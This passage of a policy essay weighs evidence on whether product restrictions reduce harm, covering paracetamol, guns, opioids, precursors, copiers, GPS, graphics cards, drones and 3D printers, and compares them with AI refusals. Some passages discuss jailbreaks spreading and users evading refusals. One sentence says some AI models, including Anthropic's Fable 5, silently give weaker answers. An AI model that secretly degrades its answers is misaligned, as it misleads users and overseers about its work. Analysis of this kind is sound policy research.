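Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, reply that aspirin is a poor comparison, because the law restricted aspirin too. Doctors were also moving to antidepressants that are less toxic in overdose, so deaths from antidepressants would have fallen anyway. And failing to detect a difference between two trends doesn't prove there was none. Even so, they think the effect was "far more modest than hoped". They note that two Scottish studies found no change, and they blame weak compliance. Three years after the law, 46% of overdose patients in a London study had bought potentially toxic amounts against the spirit of the law.

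The longer run of data that Hawton and colleagues published in 2013 helps but doesn't settle the matter. Deaths from other drugs also fell after the law, by 25%, but without the sudden drop seen in paracetamol deaths, and adjusting for them barely changed the estimate. But the sudden drop in paracetamol deaths disappears if the analysis starts from January 1998, when pack sizes had already begun to change.

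As a rough check, suppose that paracetamol deaths would have fallen by 25% without the law, as deaths from other drugs did. Out of every 100 deaths that the old trend predicted, 75 would have happened without the law, and 57 happened with it. The law would then have prevented 18 deaths, not 43, a reduction of 24%. So it probably saved lives, though perhaps fewer than half as many as the usual figure suggests.

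Paracetamol overdose also remains very common. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* estimates 50,000 hospital visits a year for paracetamol alone, and reports concerns that special offers in some shops have made the drug easier to buy again. A restriction that depends on shopkeepers can weaken even while the law stays in place. Australia introduced its own pack limits in February 2025, which may eventually provide another test.

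### Waiting for a gun

A waiting period makes gun buyers wait, typically two to seven days, before collecting the gun. It doesn't affect guns people already own or stop anyone willing to wait.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, studied every change in American states' waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. They extended the difference-in-differences method to many states and years, with the model

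ln *r* = α + λ + β*W* + γ*B* + δ*X* + ε.

Here *r* is the rate of gun homicide or gun suicide in one state in one year. α captures lasting differences between states, and λ captures changes that affect all states in the same year. *W* is 1 if the state has a waiting period, and *B* is 1 if it requires background checks when dealers sell handguns. *X* stands for other influences, such as poverty, alcohol consumption and the age of the population, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β is the effect of waiting periods.

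Luca and colleagues estimated that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17%. States may adopt waiting periods when violence is about to fall for other reasons, so they also looked at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states between 1994 and 1998, whether or not those states wanted one. The estimate was again 17%. Homicides without a gun did not change significantly, so there was no sign that people switched to other weapons. However, the Act also introduced background checks, and separating their effect from that of the wait depends on the statistical model.

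The evidence on suicide was weaker. Gun suicides fell by 7–11%, but this finding didn't hold up when the model included a separate long-term trend for each state. Some versions of the model also suggested that a few people switched to other methods.

Other researchers have found almost the reverse. Griffin Edwards and his co-authors reported in *The Economic Journal* that waiting periods prevent suicides but not homicides, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where he works. In a preliminary working paper, *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026) estimate a 12% fall in gun suicides and find no evidence that people switched to other methods. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, estimates that gun suicides were 2% lower from the fifth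 year after a state introduced a waiting period, with a 71% probability that the law reduced them at all. For gun homicides, it estimates a 1% reduction, with a 53% probability that the law reduced them.

The effect on suicide therefore has broader support than the effect on homicide, although the size of the suicide effect is uncertain. One would expect this if the delay works mainly by giving an impulse time to pass. The 17% figure for homicide is too far from the other results to rely on by itself.

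ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026) summarises a study by Arnold and Priestley, who used county death records from 1991 to 2019. They found that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by about 2%. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state with no waiting period, and smaller nearer the border, where people could get around the law more easily.

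#### How strong the evidence is

RAND spent a decade reviewing research on American gun laws. The fifth and last scheduled edition of its review covers 207 studies of 18 types of policy (RAND, 2026). *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the review found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, but only limited evidence that they reduce total suicides and gun homicides.

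The review's ratings describe how many good studies agree, not how large an effect is. This is why the evidence can be rated better for homicides in general than for gun homicides, even though a waiting period for guns is unlikely to prevent other killings. In an earlier edition, evidence was "moderate" if at least two studies supported a conclusion and none contradicted it (The Trace, 2020). Daniel Webster, a gun policy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, called the review a great resource but objected that it lumped together laws that could have distinct effects.

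Safe-storage laws hold adults responsible for keeping guns away from children. Napoletano reports "supportive" evidence, the highest rating, that they reduce gun suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among children and adolescents. Many crises are short, and a teenager who can't open a locked cabinet may have no other way to get a gun, though the lock may not stop one who knows where the key is. Safe-storage laws also apply to guns already in people's homes, while many other gun laws mainly affect new purchases, according to RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023). Restrictions on new sales take a long time to have much effect when most of the dangerous product is already in circulation.

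#### Magazine limits

Limits on large-capacity magazines restrict how many shots someone can fire before reloading. This interrupts an attack but doesn't prevent it.

*Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026) cites RAND's findings on these limits. It was published by NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, which opposes them. RAND rates the evidence on total homicides and gun homicides as inconclusive, and finds limited evidence that the bans reduce mass shootings and the deaths they cause. Inconclusive evidence doesn't show that the bans have no effect, so it doesn't support NRA-ILA's conclusion that they don't work.

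Any effect of magazine limits on ordinary homicide is likely to be small, because a limit can make a difference only in attacks involving more than ten shots. A 2004 study for the US Department of Justice, which NRA-ILA quotes, found that relatively few attacks involve that many. A limit should matter most in mass shootings, but these are so rare that a real effect would be hard to distinguish from chance.

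NRA-ILA also quotes the criminologist James Alan Fox, who argues that mass killers plan methodically and find the means despite legal obstacles. That would suggest magazine limits are least useful against them, but the limited evidence points the other way. This may be because a restriction can reduce the harm of an attack without deterring the attacker, much as smaller packs seem to have made overdoses less deadly but not less common. The evidence is too weak to confirm this explanation.

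### Engine immobilisers

An immobiliser is an electronic device that stops a car from starting without the right key. Skilled thieves can defeat it, but opportunists usually can't. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in new cars from 1998. *The Engine Immobiliser: A Non-Starter for Car Thieves* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016) compares older and newer cars in the Netherlands and estimates that immobilisers reduced overall car theft by roughly 40%, after allowing for thieves who switched to older cars without them.

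The United States had no such rule, and Hyundai and Kia sold many cheaper models there without immobilisers. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by American insurers, found that immobilisers were standard on only 26% of the two companies' 2015 models, compared with 96% of other makers'. For years this didn't cause an exceptional number of thefts. Then videos on social media taught many more people how to steal the cars, and theft claims rose several-fold even though the cars were no easier to steal than before.

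In 2023 the companies began offering a free software update. The Institute later found that theft claims were more than 50% lower for cars with the update than for similar cars without it. Some of the difference could be due to the owners, since people who bother to get an update may also park more carefully. Vandalism claims were higher for the updated cars, probably because thieves still broke in before discovering they couldn't drive away. This is a form of substitution, but a break-in does much less harm than the theft of a car.

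### Which kinds of AI misuse are similar

These obstacles seem to work best when people act on impulse, have little skill and can't easily find an equally harmful alternative. The last condition is the least likely to hold, as the reformulation of opioid painkillers shows.

Some AI misuse fits this pattern. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate is often acting on a whim and may not know how to make one without an app. Someone vaguely considering a first fraud may lose interest if a chatbot won't write the messages. In both cases, a refusal could prevent harm even though a more persistent person would get around it.

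But a waiting period delays a gun buyer for days whatever he does, whereas a user can reword a refused request in seconds, while still in the same mood. Suspending the user's account is closer to a cooling-off period, provided the user can't simply open another one.

Alternatives are also easier to reach for AI users than for gun buyers. Arnold and Priestley found that waiting periods worked best at least 50 miles from a state without one, whereas an AI user may be able to open another model in a new browser tab. If only one developer refuses to make sexual images of real people, its users are like gun buyers who live next to a state without a waiting period. The refusal becomes more useful if the other popular services also refuse, because the user must then find an obscure service or learn to run a model at home. This is a reason to expect more from restrictions that many developers share,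 though the gun evidence applies to chatbots only by analogy.

The Hyundai and Kia thefts resemble the spread of a universal jailbreak. But a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can fix it for every user at once, while the carmakers had to wait for millions of owners to accept an update.

Ransomware gangs bear little resemblance to the people in any of these cases, because they have skills and expect to be paid. Someone who spends months planning a pathogen attack resembles those people even less, because a delay of a few days would hardly matter.

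## Substitution: opioids, drug ingredients and explosives

Limits on paracetamol packs led some people to switch to a less dangerous drug. Restricting the painkiller OxyContin may have led some people to switch to a more dangerous one, and sceptics often cite this case as proof that restricting one product only moves the harm elsewhere.

### The OxyContin reformulation

OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine. Purdue Pharma introduced it in 1996 as a pill that released its dose slowly over 12 hours. Crushing the pill released the whole dose at once, which made the drug more attractive to misuse and more likely to kill. By 2010, annual sales were more than $3 billion.

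In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original OxyContin and replaced it with a pill that was hard to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed the new pill whole got the same pain relief. People could still swallow too many, and some found ways to crush or dissolve the new pill, although these probably took too much time for most people.

The restriction did reduce the misuse it targeted. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports that self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Ten years after the change, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 20 to 7 that it had meaningfully reduced snorting and injecting, according to Fierce Pharma's *Purdue Pharma's reformulated OxyContin may not curb opioid abuse, FDA panel says*. But Pink Sheet's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via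 Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse* reports that the FDA itself thought it was unclear whether overdoses had fallen or the public had benefited overall.

#### Comparing states

Every state got the new pill at the same time, so Alpert and colleagues compared states where many people had misused OxyContin with states where few had. In a national survey covering 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused it in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Their basic model is

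*Y* = α + γ + δ*M* + ε.

Here *Y* is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in one state in one year, and *M* is the state's misuse rate before the change. As in the model of waiting periods, the other terms allow for differences between states, nationwide changes and an unexplained remainder. δ has a separate value for each year and measures how much more heroin deaths rose between 2009 and that year in states where *M* was higher.

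Before the reformulation, δ was close to zero, so heroin deaths had followed similar paths in both kinds of state. It rose in 2011 and kept rising. By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000. It was also associated with a 0.8 percentage point fall in OxyContin misuse. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 for each percentage-point fall in misuse.

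One percentage point is more than the gap between Illinois and Rhode Island. A more typical gap, one standard deviation, was associated with about 0.57 extra heroin deaths per 100,000. The average heroin death rate before the change was 1.06 per 100,000.

Heroin deaths rose by 101% nationally between 2010 and 2013, and the model predicts they would have risen by only 21% without the reformulation. This is the source of the widely quoted claim that the reformulation caused up to 80% of the rise. The 21% figure is for a country where nobody had misused OxyContin, and no state was close to that. The paper's introduction also calls the same rise "three-fold", which doesn't match 101%. It therefore seems safer to conclude only that the reformulation may have caused most of the rise.

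A general crackdown on opioids could have produced a similar pattern, so Alpert and colleagues also controlled for earlier misuse of all prescription painkillers. Only OxyContin misuse predicted the growth in heroin deaths. The result also held when they excluded Florida, which was closing clinics that sold opioids freely. Heroin had not become cheaper in the states with the most OxyContin misuse relative to the others.

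They found no significant change in total overdose deaths over the first three years. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest rise or fall, but they don't support the idea that the new pill saved many lives.

#### One death for another

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) used monthly data to date the change more precisely. They tested each month from 2009 to 2011 as a possible turning point and picked the best fit. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began rising sharply in September. None of the seven other opioids they examined showed a significant downturn in that quarter. Any rival explanation has to account for a sudden change that affected oxycodone but not similar drugs.

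They conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the reformulation prevented. But their test only failed to detect a change in the trend of heroin and opioid deaths combined, which doesn't prove that the two effects cancelled exactly.

The differences between states are more informative. Evans and colleagues sorted states by how much oxycodone they had received and by how many heroin deaths they had, which served as a measure of how easy heroin was to buy. Where oxycodone use was high but heroin was relatively scarce, combined deaths fell relative to their earlier trend. Where both were common, combined deaths didn't fall and may have risen slightly. This resembles the finding that gun waiting periods work less well near a state that doesn't have one.

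Their figures also show why a small amount of switching could cancel the benefit of a large fall in misuse. They estimate that 0.15% of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. If so, heroin is about 3.3 times as harmful (*k* = 3.3 in the formula for total harm). For each person who switches to heroin, more than two other painkiller users must then give up drugs entirely to keep deaths from rising.

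Few people seem to have stopped misusing drugs. Alpert and colleagues cite a small survey of OxyContin users in treatment, in which a third had replaced it with other drugs, mostly heroin, and only 3% said they had stopped. People in treatment aren't typical of all users, and the survey would miss anyone who quit without help. People who are already addicted also have a much stronger reason to find a substitute than someone acting on an impulse that may pass within an hour.

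#### When the substitute becomes deadlier

Three years of data were too few to show the reformulation's long-run effect, because a pill that was harder to misuse might have led fewer people into addiction over time, even if existing users switched to heroin. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison between states to 2017 and found that the harm grew. They estimate that the reformulation added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013, an increase of 14%, and 11.6 per 100,000 in 2017, which more than doubled the death rate.

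They attribute most of this growth to fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin. On their account, the reformulation sent many new customers to illegal dealers, who later began using fentanyl as a cheap filler in heroin. Cocaine deaths also grew faster in states where OxyContin misuse had earlier been more common, but cocaine deaths that didn't involve synthetic opioids showed little of this pattern. Some of the victims may therefore have been cocaine users who had never misused OxyContin. The formula leaves these people out and treats the danger of the substitute as fixed, although the substitute was becoming deadlier.

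Powell and Pacula found no sign that fewer people were becoming addicted. First-time admissions for heroin treatment grew faster in the states most exposed to the reformulation. An earlier rough calculation by Evans and colleagues suggested that the reformulation might eventually prevent only about 120 heroin and opioid deaths a year.

The estimate for 2017 is much less secure than the one for 2013. It implies that overdose deaths would have gradually declined without the reformulation, and Powell and Pacula acknowledge that this may result from extrapolating the model too far. Geography could also bias the comparison. Fentanyl spread first in the eastern states, where dealers sold heroin as a white powder, and several of those states had high OxyContin misuse. If fentanyl would have reached them early anyway, the model attributes too many deaths to the reformulation. Powell and Pacula adjust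 for general painkiller misuse and some features of each state's population, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

#### Doubts about the switch to heroin

*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021) argues that most people switched to generic oxycodone, a much closer substitute than heroin. It estimates that generics replaced 68% of the OxyContin that people stopped using. Once the statistical model includes generic oxycodone, a state's exposure to OxyContin no longer significantly predicts its heroin deaths. Leaving generics out reproduces the earlier findings.

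On this reading, the reformulation didn't cause the heroin epidemic, but it didn't achieve much either, because similar pills were still on sale. The two accounts are hard to separate, since states with more OxyContin misuse also tended to receive more oxycodone of all kinds.

Other evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply switched from prescription opioids to heroin. *Increases in Heroin Overdose Deaths*, which covers 28 American states from 2010 to 2012, found that changes in heroin death rates were positively correlated with changes in death rates from prescription opioids. If people were only exchanging one drug for the other, the correlation should be negative. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* cites research that dates the move to heroin to before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths began rising slowly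 in 2007, but argue that this doesn't explain the abrupt acceleration after the reformulation.

The new pill probably contributed to the rise in heroin deaths, given the timing, but how much is uncertain. The finding that total overdose deaths did not clearly fall is better established, because it doesn't depend on which drug people switched to.

### Methamphetamine ingredients

After the OxyContin reformulation, only users could switch to substitutes, because Purdue was the only maker of the pill. When a government restricts the ingredients of an illegal drug, the makers can also switch, to other ingredients.

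In 1995 American authorities shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the ingredients used to make methamphetamine in the country. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found in *The War on Drugs* (2009) that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50% and admissions for drug treatment by 35%, but neither property nor violent crime fell substantially.

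The price returned to its old level within four months as producers found other sources. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months.

The benefit was temporary but considerable. If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the total avoided would equal about four and a half months of normal admissions (0.5 × 18 ÷ 2). That is a good result for a single operation against two companies, even though methamphetamine use later began to grow again.

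Later restrictions had the same problem. Alpert and colleagues cite two studies that found controls on particular ingredients raised prices only briefly, because producers switched to ingredients the law didn't cover. Congress also put cold medicines containing one ingredient behind the pharmacy counter, which made small-scale production harder. But large producers in Mexico could supply the American market without buying from American pharmacies.

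### Explosives ingredients

Many chemicals that can be used in homemade bombs are also used in homes, gardens and workshops. The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, divides the most worrying ones into two lists. Members of the public may buy chemicals on the restricted list only up to set concentrations, unless their country issues licences and they have one. Chemicals on the other list stay on open sale. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions involving chemicals on either list to the authorities within 24 hours.

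The US National Academies compared similar controls in *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals* (2018), including banning sales to the public, requiring a licence and recording each purchase. American rules at the time focused much more on large commercial quantities than on purchases by individuals in shops and online. The report noted that bombers might switch to other chemicals or weapons, and it called for a more rigorous analysis of costs and benefits before the government chose specific rules.

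Organised groups have switched materials in response to restrictions. Afghanistan banned a common fertiliser in 2010 because insurgents were making bombs from it. They kept smuggling it in, and American officials later reported that they were turning to a different chemical. But an insurgency with suppliers and experienced bomb-makers is a severe test of a ban. A lone attacker may lack the knowledge to change his plan, and may have to start again.

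Nobody has shown how often this substitution happens. Bombings are too rare in most countries for an interrupted time series to detect a change. Attackers in several European cities have used vehicles and knives, which need no chemicals, but they might have chosen these even if every explosive ingredient had been on open sale.

Reports of suspicious purchases are useful even if bombers can switch to other ingredients, because an attempt to buy is evidence. In 2011 a chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas. Investigators found that he was planning a bombing, and a court sentenced him to life in prison. In Norway, the security service received a tip about a chemical purchase by Anders Breivik months before he killed 77 people in July 2011, but didn't follow it up in time. These two cases can't establish how many attacks such reports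 prevent, but they show that the benefit depends on how the authorities respond as well as on whether sellers report.

### How often crime moves

OxyContin is a poor guide to how often displacement happens, since people write about it because it went so badly. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder or riskier. The evaluations included 574 checks for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of these checks, and the opposite, a fall in crime beyond what the measure covered, appeared in 27%.

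In the 13 evaluations where the two effects could be compared, when crime moved to nearby places, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction in the original place.

When a measure also reduces crime outside the area it targets, criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits. For example, a thief who hears about hidden cameras in one car park may avoid the next one too. In *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (2019), Anthony Braga and colleagues later reviewed 65 studies of policing concentrated on small, high-crime areas. They also found that surrounding areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer.

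These reviews are good evidence that blocked crime isn't always displaced, but weaker evidence that displacement is rare. Evaluators mostly look for displacement nearby, so they may miss a burglar who moves to another city or takes up fraud. The percentages also give every observation equal weight regardless of harm, although one case in which users of a painkiller switched to fentanyl would outweigh a dozen in which shoplifting wasn't displaced.

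### Why the results differ

OxyContin differs from ordinary theft partly because demand for opioids is stronger. Someone who steals from cars because it is easy can stop when it gets harder, while someone addicted to opioids faces withdrawal. An insurgent group's demand for explosives is also persistent, since the group will still want to attack after losing access to one ingredient.

Strong demand undermines a restriction less when there is no close substitute. This is probably why combined deaths fell in states where people used a lot of oxycodone but couldn't easily find heroin. But a close substitute may be no more dangerous than the original. Switching to generic oxycodone would have left OxyContin misusers about as badly off as before, while switching to heroin exposed them to a greater risk of death, and later to fentanyl.

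It also matters who can observe the substitute. A bomber who switches from a banned chemical to one that shops must report can still be caught. OxyContin misusers who switched to heroin left a market where companies recorded shipments and controlled the dose, and entered one where nobody did either. Similarly, a would-be misuser who leaves a monitored AI service for an unrestricted model on his own computer may become harder to detect.

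## Workarounds: copiers, satellite signals, graphics cards, drones and 3D printers

Some people defeat a restriction instead of switching to another product. If they publish their method, others can copy it without understanding how it works. General-purpose devices such as printers and computer chips are especially vulnerable, because the restriction has to single out a few harmful uses among many legitimate ones. Experts have defeated several such restrictions, but researchers have rarely measured how much misuse followed.

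### Banknotes in copiers and image software

Many colour copiers, scanners and image-editing programs stop processing an image when they detect certain features of banknotes in the major currencies. Manufacturers do this under an international agreement, according to *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), a National Research Council report for the US government bureau that prints dollars.

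Central banks supply banknote-detection software without publishing how it works, but some details have become public. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, identified a pattern of small circles that a colour copier used to recognise banknotes. Adobe added banknote detection to its image editor Photoshop in 2003 without telling customers. They noticed within months and began sharing workarounds online, so others could evade that check with a search and some patience.

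The panel still thought that these limits "undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting", although they wouldn't stop a determined hacker. It gave no measurement of this deterrent effect, but it had data on who was counterfeiting. The typical opportunist was about 18, worked alone and printed a few notes at a time on equipment bought for something else. Professional criminals mostly used printing presses. The best forgeries reproduced the government's own process, and the panel believed their makers worked for a state. A limit in an office copier hardly affects either of these last two groups. The National Research Council nonetheless considered casual counterfeiters the most significant threat, because there were so many of them and they were so scattered.

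In the 2005 fiscal year, people in the United States passed about $56 million in counterfeit notes that the authorities later detected. Notes from inkjet printers and copiers made up $31 million of this, and professionals' notes made up most of the rest. Of the professionals' notes they detected at home and abroad, the authorities seized 48% by value before anyone could spend them, compared with 19% of the notes made on office equipment. Professionals build up stockpiles that investigators can find, while someone who prints a few notes at a time does not. The restriction is therefore aimed at the people whom the police are least able to stop in advance.

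None of this shows how many people gave up when a copier wouldn't copy a banknote. Under 20% of the counterfeiting operations that the authorities shut down in 1995 used digital equipment, compared with 93% in 2001. This rise doesn't show that the restriction failed, because good printers became cheap in the same years and nobody knows how fast counterfeiting would have grown without the restriction.

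The National Research Council panel also compared stopping people from making counterfeit notes with stopping them from spending the notes. In its made-up example, one security feature deters 10% of attempts to make a note and 90% of attempts to spend one, while another does the reverse. The first leaves only a third as much fake money in circulation as the second, because notes that cashiers can't recognise as fake keep changing hands. But the panel points out that passing a fake on again causes no further monetary loss. If each note can be tried only once, either feature lets through 9% of the original harm (0.9 × 0.1), so the example is a weaker argument for relying on cashiers than it appears.

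### A deliberate error in GPS

The US Department of Defense let anyone use its satellite navigation system but gave civilians a less accurate signal. From 1990, a feature called Selective Availability added a changing error to the civilian signal, so that a receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. This was meant to deny enemies the accuracy that American forces had.

Engineers knew how to work around the restriction before it was introduced. A receiver at a precisely surveyed location could measure the error and broadcast a correction to receivers nearby. Surveyors and shipping companies bought the extra equipment this required, and in the 1990s the US Coast Guard built a network of correction stations along the coast, so one part of the government was spending public money to remove an error that another part was adding. The armed forces switched the error off during the Gulf War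 of 1990–91 because many of their soldiers were carrying civilian receivers.

President Clinton ended Selective Availability, the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals, in May 2000. The White House said this would have minimal effect on national security because the armed forces could now deny the signal in a particular region. No public figures show how many attacks the error had prevented, or whether attackers did more harm once it was gone. While it was in place, anyone with the right equipment and in range of a correction signal could remove the error, and a hostile government could have set up its own correction station. The people still affected were hikers, drivers and others without the extra equipment.

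#### Visible and secret limits

Users could detect both restrictions, since a copier stops and a stationary GPS receiver reports a changing position. Anyone at a known location could also measure the GPS error exactly and subtract it. A user whose photocopy is refused can tell that the machine recognised something, but not what it recognised or how much would have to change for the copy to go through.

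Keeping the rule secret slows down people who need to know it to get around the check. It does much less to stop someone who can remove the whole check, as the Photoshop users did. It can also confuse honest users, who may not be able to tell a restriction from a fault.

Hiding the fact that a restriction exists is harder. A silent reduction in quality stays hidden only if users have nothing to compare the result with, and GPS users could check their positions against a map. The same problem applies to AI models that deliberately give weaker answers without saying so, including Anthropic's Fable 5.

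But visibility probably mattered less to the fate of Selective Availability than the number of people it annoyed. It degraded navigation for every civilian, including industries with money and engineers, so legitimate users developed the workaround, and any misuser could have benefited from it. Banknote detection affects few honest people, and few of them have a reason to spend months defeating it. False positives therefore burden legitimate users and may also reduce the harm that a restriction prevents, because they give talented people with no bad intentions a reason to break it. Similarly, an AI model that refuses too many harmless questions gives ordinary users a motive to look for jailbreaks and share them.

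### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021 video-game players could hardly buy a graphics card, because people were buying them in bulk to mine, or earn, the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Mining required vast numbers of calculations, which graphics cards do very well. In February Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, released a card that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed. It sold miners a separate line of products and later put the limit in most of its other gaming cards. Mining was legal, so this was misuse only to Nvidia, but the company faced the familiar problem of restricting one use of a general-purpose chip.

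The limit failed in stages. In March 2021, less than three weeks after the first card went on sale, Nvidia accidentally published driver software that disabled the limit on that card. It withdrew the file, but people had already copied it. In August the developers of a popular mining program restored about 70% of full speed on the newer cards, and in May 2022 others restored full speed. Miners needed no skill to benefit, because the workaround was built into the software they were already using.

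Even so, the limit on the newer cards held in full for a few months and in part for about a year, which could have mattered to a business that depends on quick returns. Suppose a card costs $900 and earns $6 a day after expenses at full speed. It pays for itself in 150 days, compared with 300 days at half speed and 214 days at 70%. A miner who expects the boom to last six months would buy only the unrestricted card. Herley's point about attackers who need to make a profit applies here too, except that Nvidia's customers could look up the profit on a website.

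Sellers asked more for older cards without the limit, which is some sign of such an effect. Yet the restricted cards also sold for well above their list prices through 2021, so gamers got less relief than Nvidia had hoped. Prices fell in 2022 as Ethereum's value collapsed, and that September Ethereum stopped using mining. A comparison of card prices before and after the limit would therefore mostly reflect changes in Ethereum's price.

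### Drones near airports

DJI, a Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, began programming them in 2013 to stay out of certain areas. A drone near a major airport would not take off, and one flying toward the airport would stop at the edge of the restricted area. DJI let verified users unlock some of these areas. By 2017 hobbyists were sharing modifications that removed the restrictions, and at least one company was selling them. DJI released updated software in response, but owners could keep their modifications by declining the update.

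In January 2025 DJI itself replaced most of the blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, as it had done in much of Europe a year earlier. It argued that the operator should be responsible for obeying the law, and that American regulators had never required the blocks. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the change and said the blocks had contributed significantly to aviation safety.

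The available data can't settle who was right. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received 411 reports of drones flying illegally near airports in the first three months of 2025, about a quarter more than in the same months of 2024. The increase fits the claim that the blocks were preventing incursions, but it has several other possible explanations. A wave of alarm about mysterious drones over New Jersey in late 2024 had made people more likely to watch the sky. The reports are also mostly sightings by pilots and members of the public, who can rarely identify a drone's maker or even be sure that they saw a drone.

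Researchers could run a better test by comparing incursions by DJI drones and other makes before and after January 2025, since most drones in the United States now have to broadcast an identification signal. If incursions rose only among DJI drones, the missing blocks would be the most likely cause. However, most of the additional flights would probably be careless rather than malicious. A simple block should stop careless hobbyists, but the comparison would provide little evidence about whether it stops someone who wants to bring down an aircraft.

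### Guns from 3D printers

A 3D printer builds objects from digital designs, usually by laying down plastic in thin layers. Cheap models cost a few hundred dollars, and people can use them to make guns or gun parts. These guns are one type of "ghost gun", a homemade firearm with no serial number for the police to trace. New York and California now want printers to detect gun designs and block their printing, much as copiers block the copying of banknotes.

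New York's governor signed the first such law on 27 May 2026 (LegiScan, *NY S09005*, 2026). It will forbid anyone to sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state unless the machine checks every file and prints only those it has determined not to be for a firearm or illegal firearm parts (New York State Senate, *S. 9005--C*, 2026). This is stricter than the restriction on copiers, which work unless they recognise a banknote. The law also covers computer-controlled machines that cut a shape out of solid material. Licensed gunsmiths who also have a federal firearms licence can ask the attorney general for permission to buy an unrestricted machine.

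Nobody has to build any of this yet. The state must first set up a working group of experts within 90 days of the law taking effect, and the group has a year to recommend minimum standards, including protections against workarounds. If it concludes that the technology isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until the group changes its mind. Otherwise the state has nine months to write them, and the sales ban starts a year after that. If each step takes the full time allowed, the ban will start in about May 2029.

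#### California's weaker version

California's governor signed a similar bill, AB 2047, on 26 September 2026, but legislators had weakened it considerably. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) shows that they removed two provisions from earlier versions. One would have banned sales of printers without the technology from a fixed date in 2029, and the other would have made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns. The law's effect now depends on whether ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards, publishes one for blocking guns. The state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether it has, starting no later than July 2027.

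If ASTM does so, the department must decide whether the standard shows the technology is feasible. It then has up to 24 months to publish requirements, and the sales ban follows a year later, according to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026). If the department accepted a standard in July 2027, the ban could therefore start as late as July 2030. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking and the ban may never start. Manufacturers help write ASTM's standards, so those who dislike the idea have little reason to hurry.

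Neither law has outcome data, because neither restricts any sales yet. *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns* (Lieb, 2026) reports that American police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes and submitted them to federal authorities in 2017, and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The federal report with these figures didn't include how many came from printers, which will also make the laws difficult to evaluate.

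In California, by contrast, recoveries of ghost guns fell by 17% in 2025 and are down 37% since 2021, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). The state tightened its rules on ghost guns in 2022. Moms Demand Action, a group that campaigned for AB 2047, presents that change as the first stage of the same effort. Researchers would have to separate any effect of the printer ban from this existing decline.

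#### Arguments for and against

Barros Farrar, in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, describes supporters as betting that most would-be gunmakers will give up when the printer blocks the design. Supporters have in mind people who can't legally buy a gun in a shop, including teenagers and people with criminal convictions. New York and California are also large enough markets that manufacturers might put the technology in every printer they sell. Lieb quotes an employee of Physna, a company that sells software for comparing shapes, who says the method is mature and ready for this purpose. He has an interest in saying so, but finding similar shapes is not an unusual task.

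The security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees. In *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), he wrote that he understood the goal of New York's proposal but that the solution "just won't work". He compared it to digital rights management, the software that tries to stop people from copying films and music. In both cases, a company tries to prevent a general-purpose computer from doing one specific thing while the computer's owner has full control of it. The comparison also fits because one person who removed the protection from a film could share the unprotected copy with everyone else.

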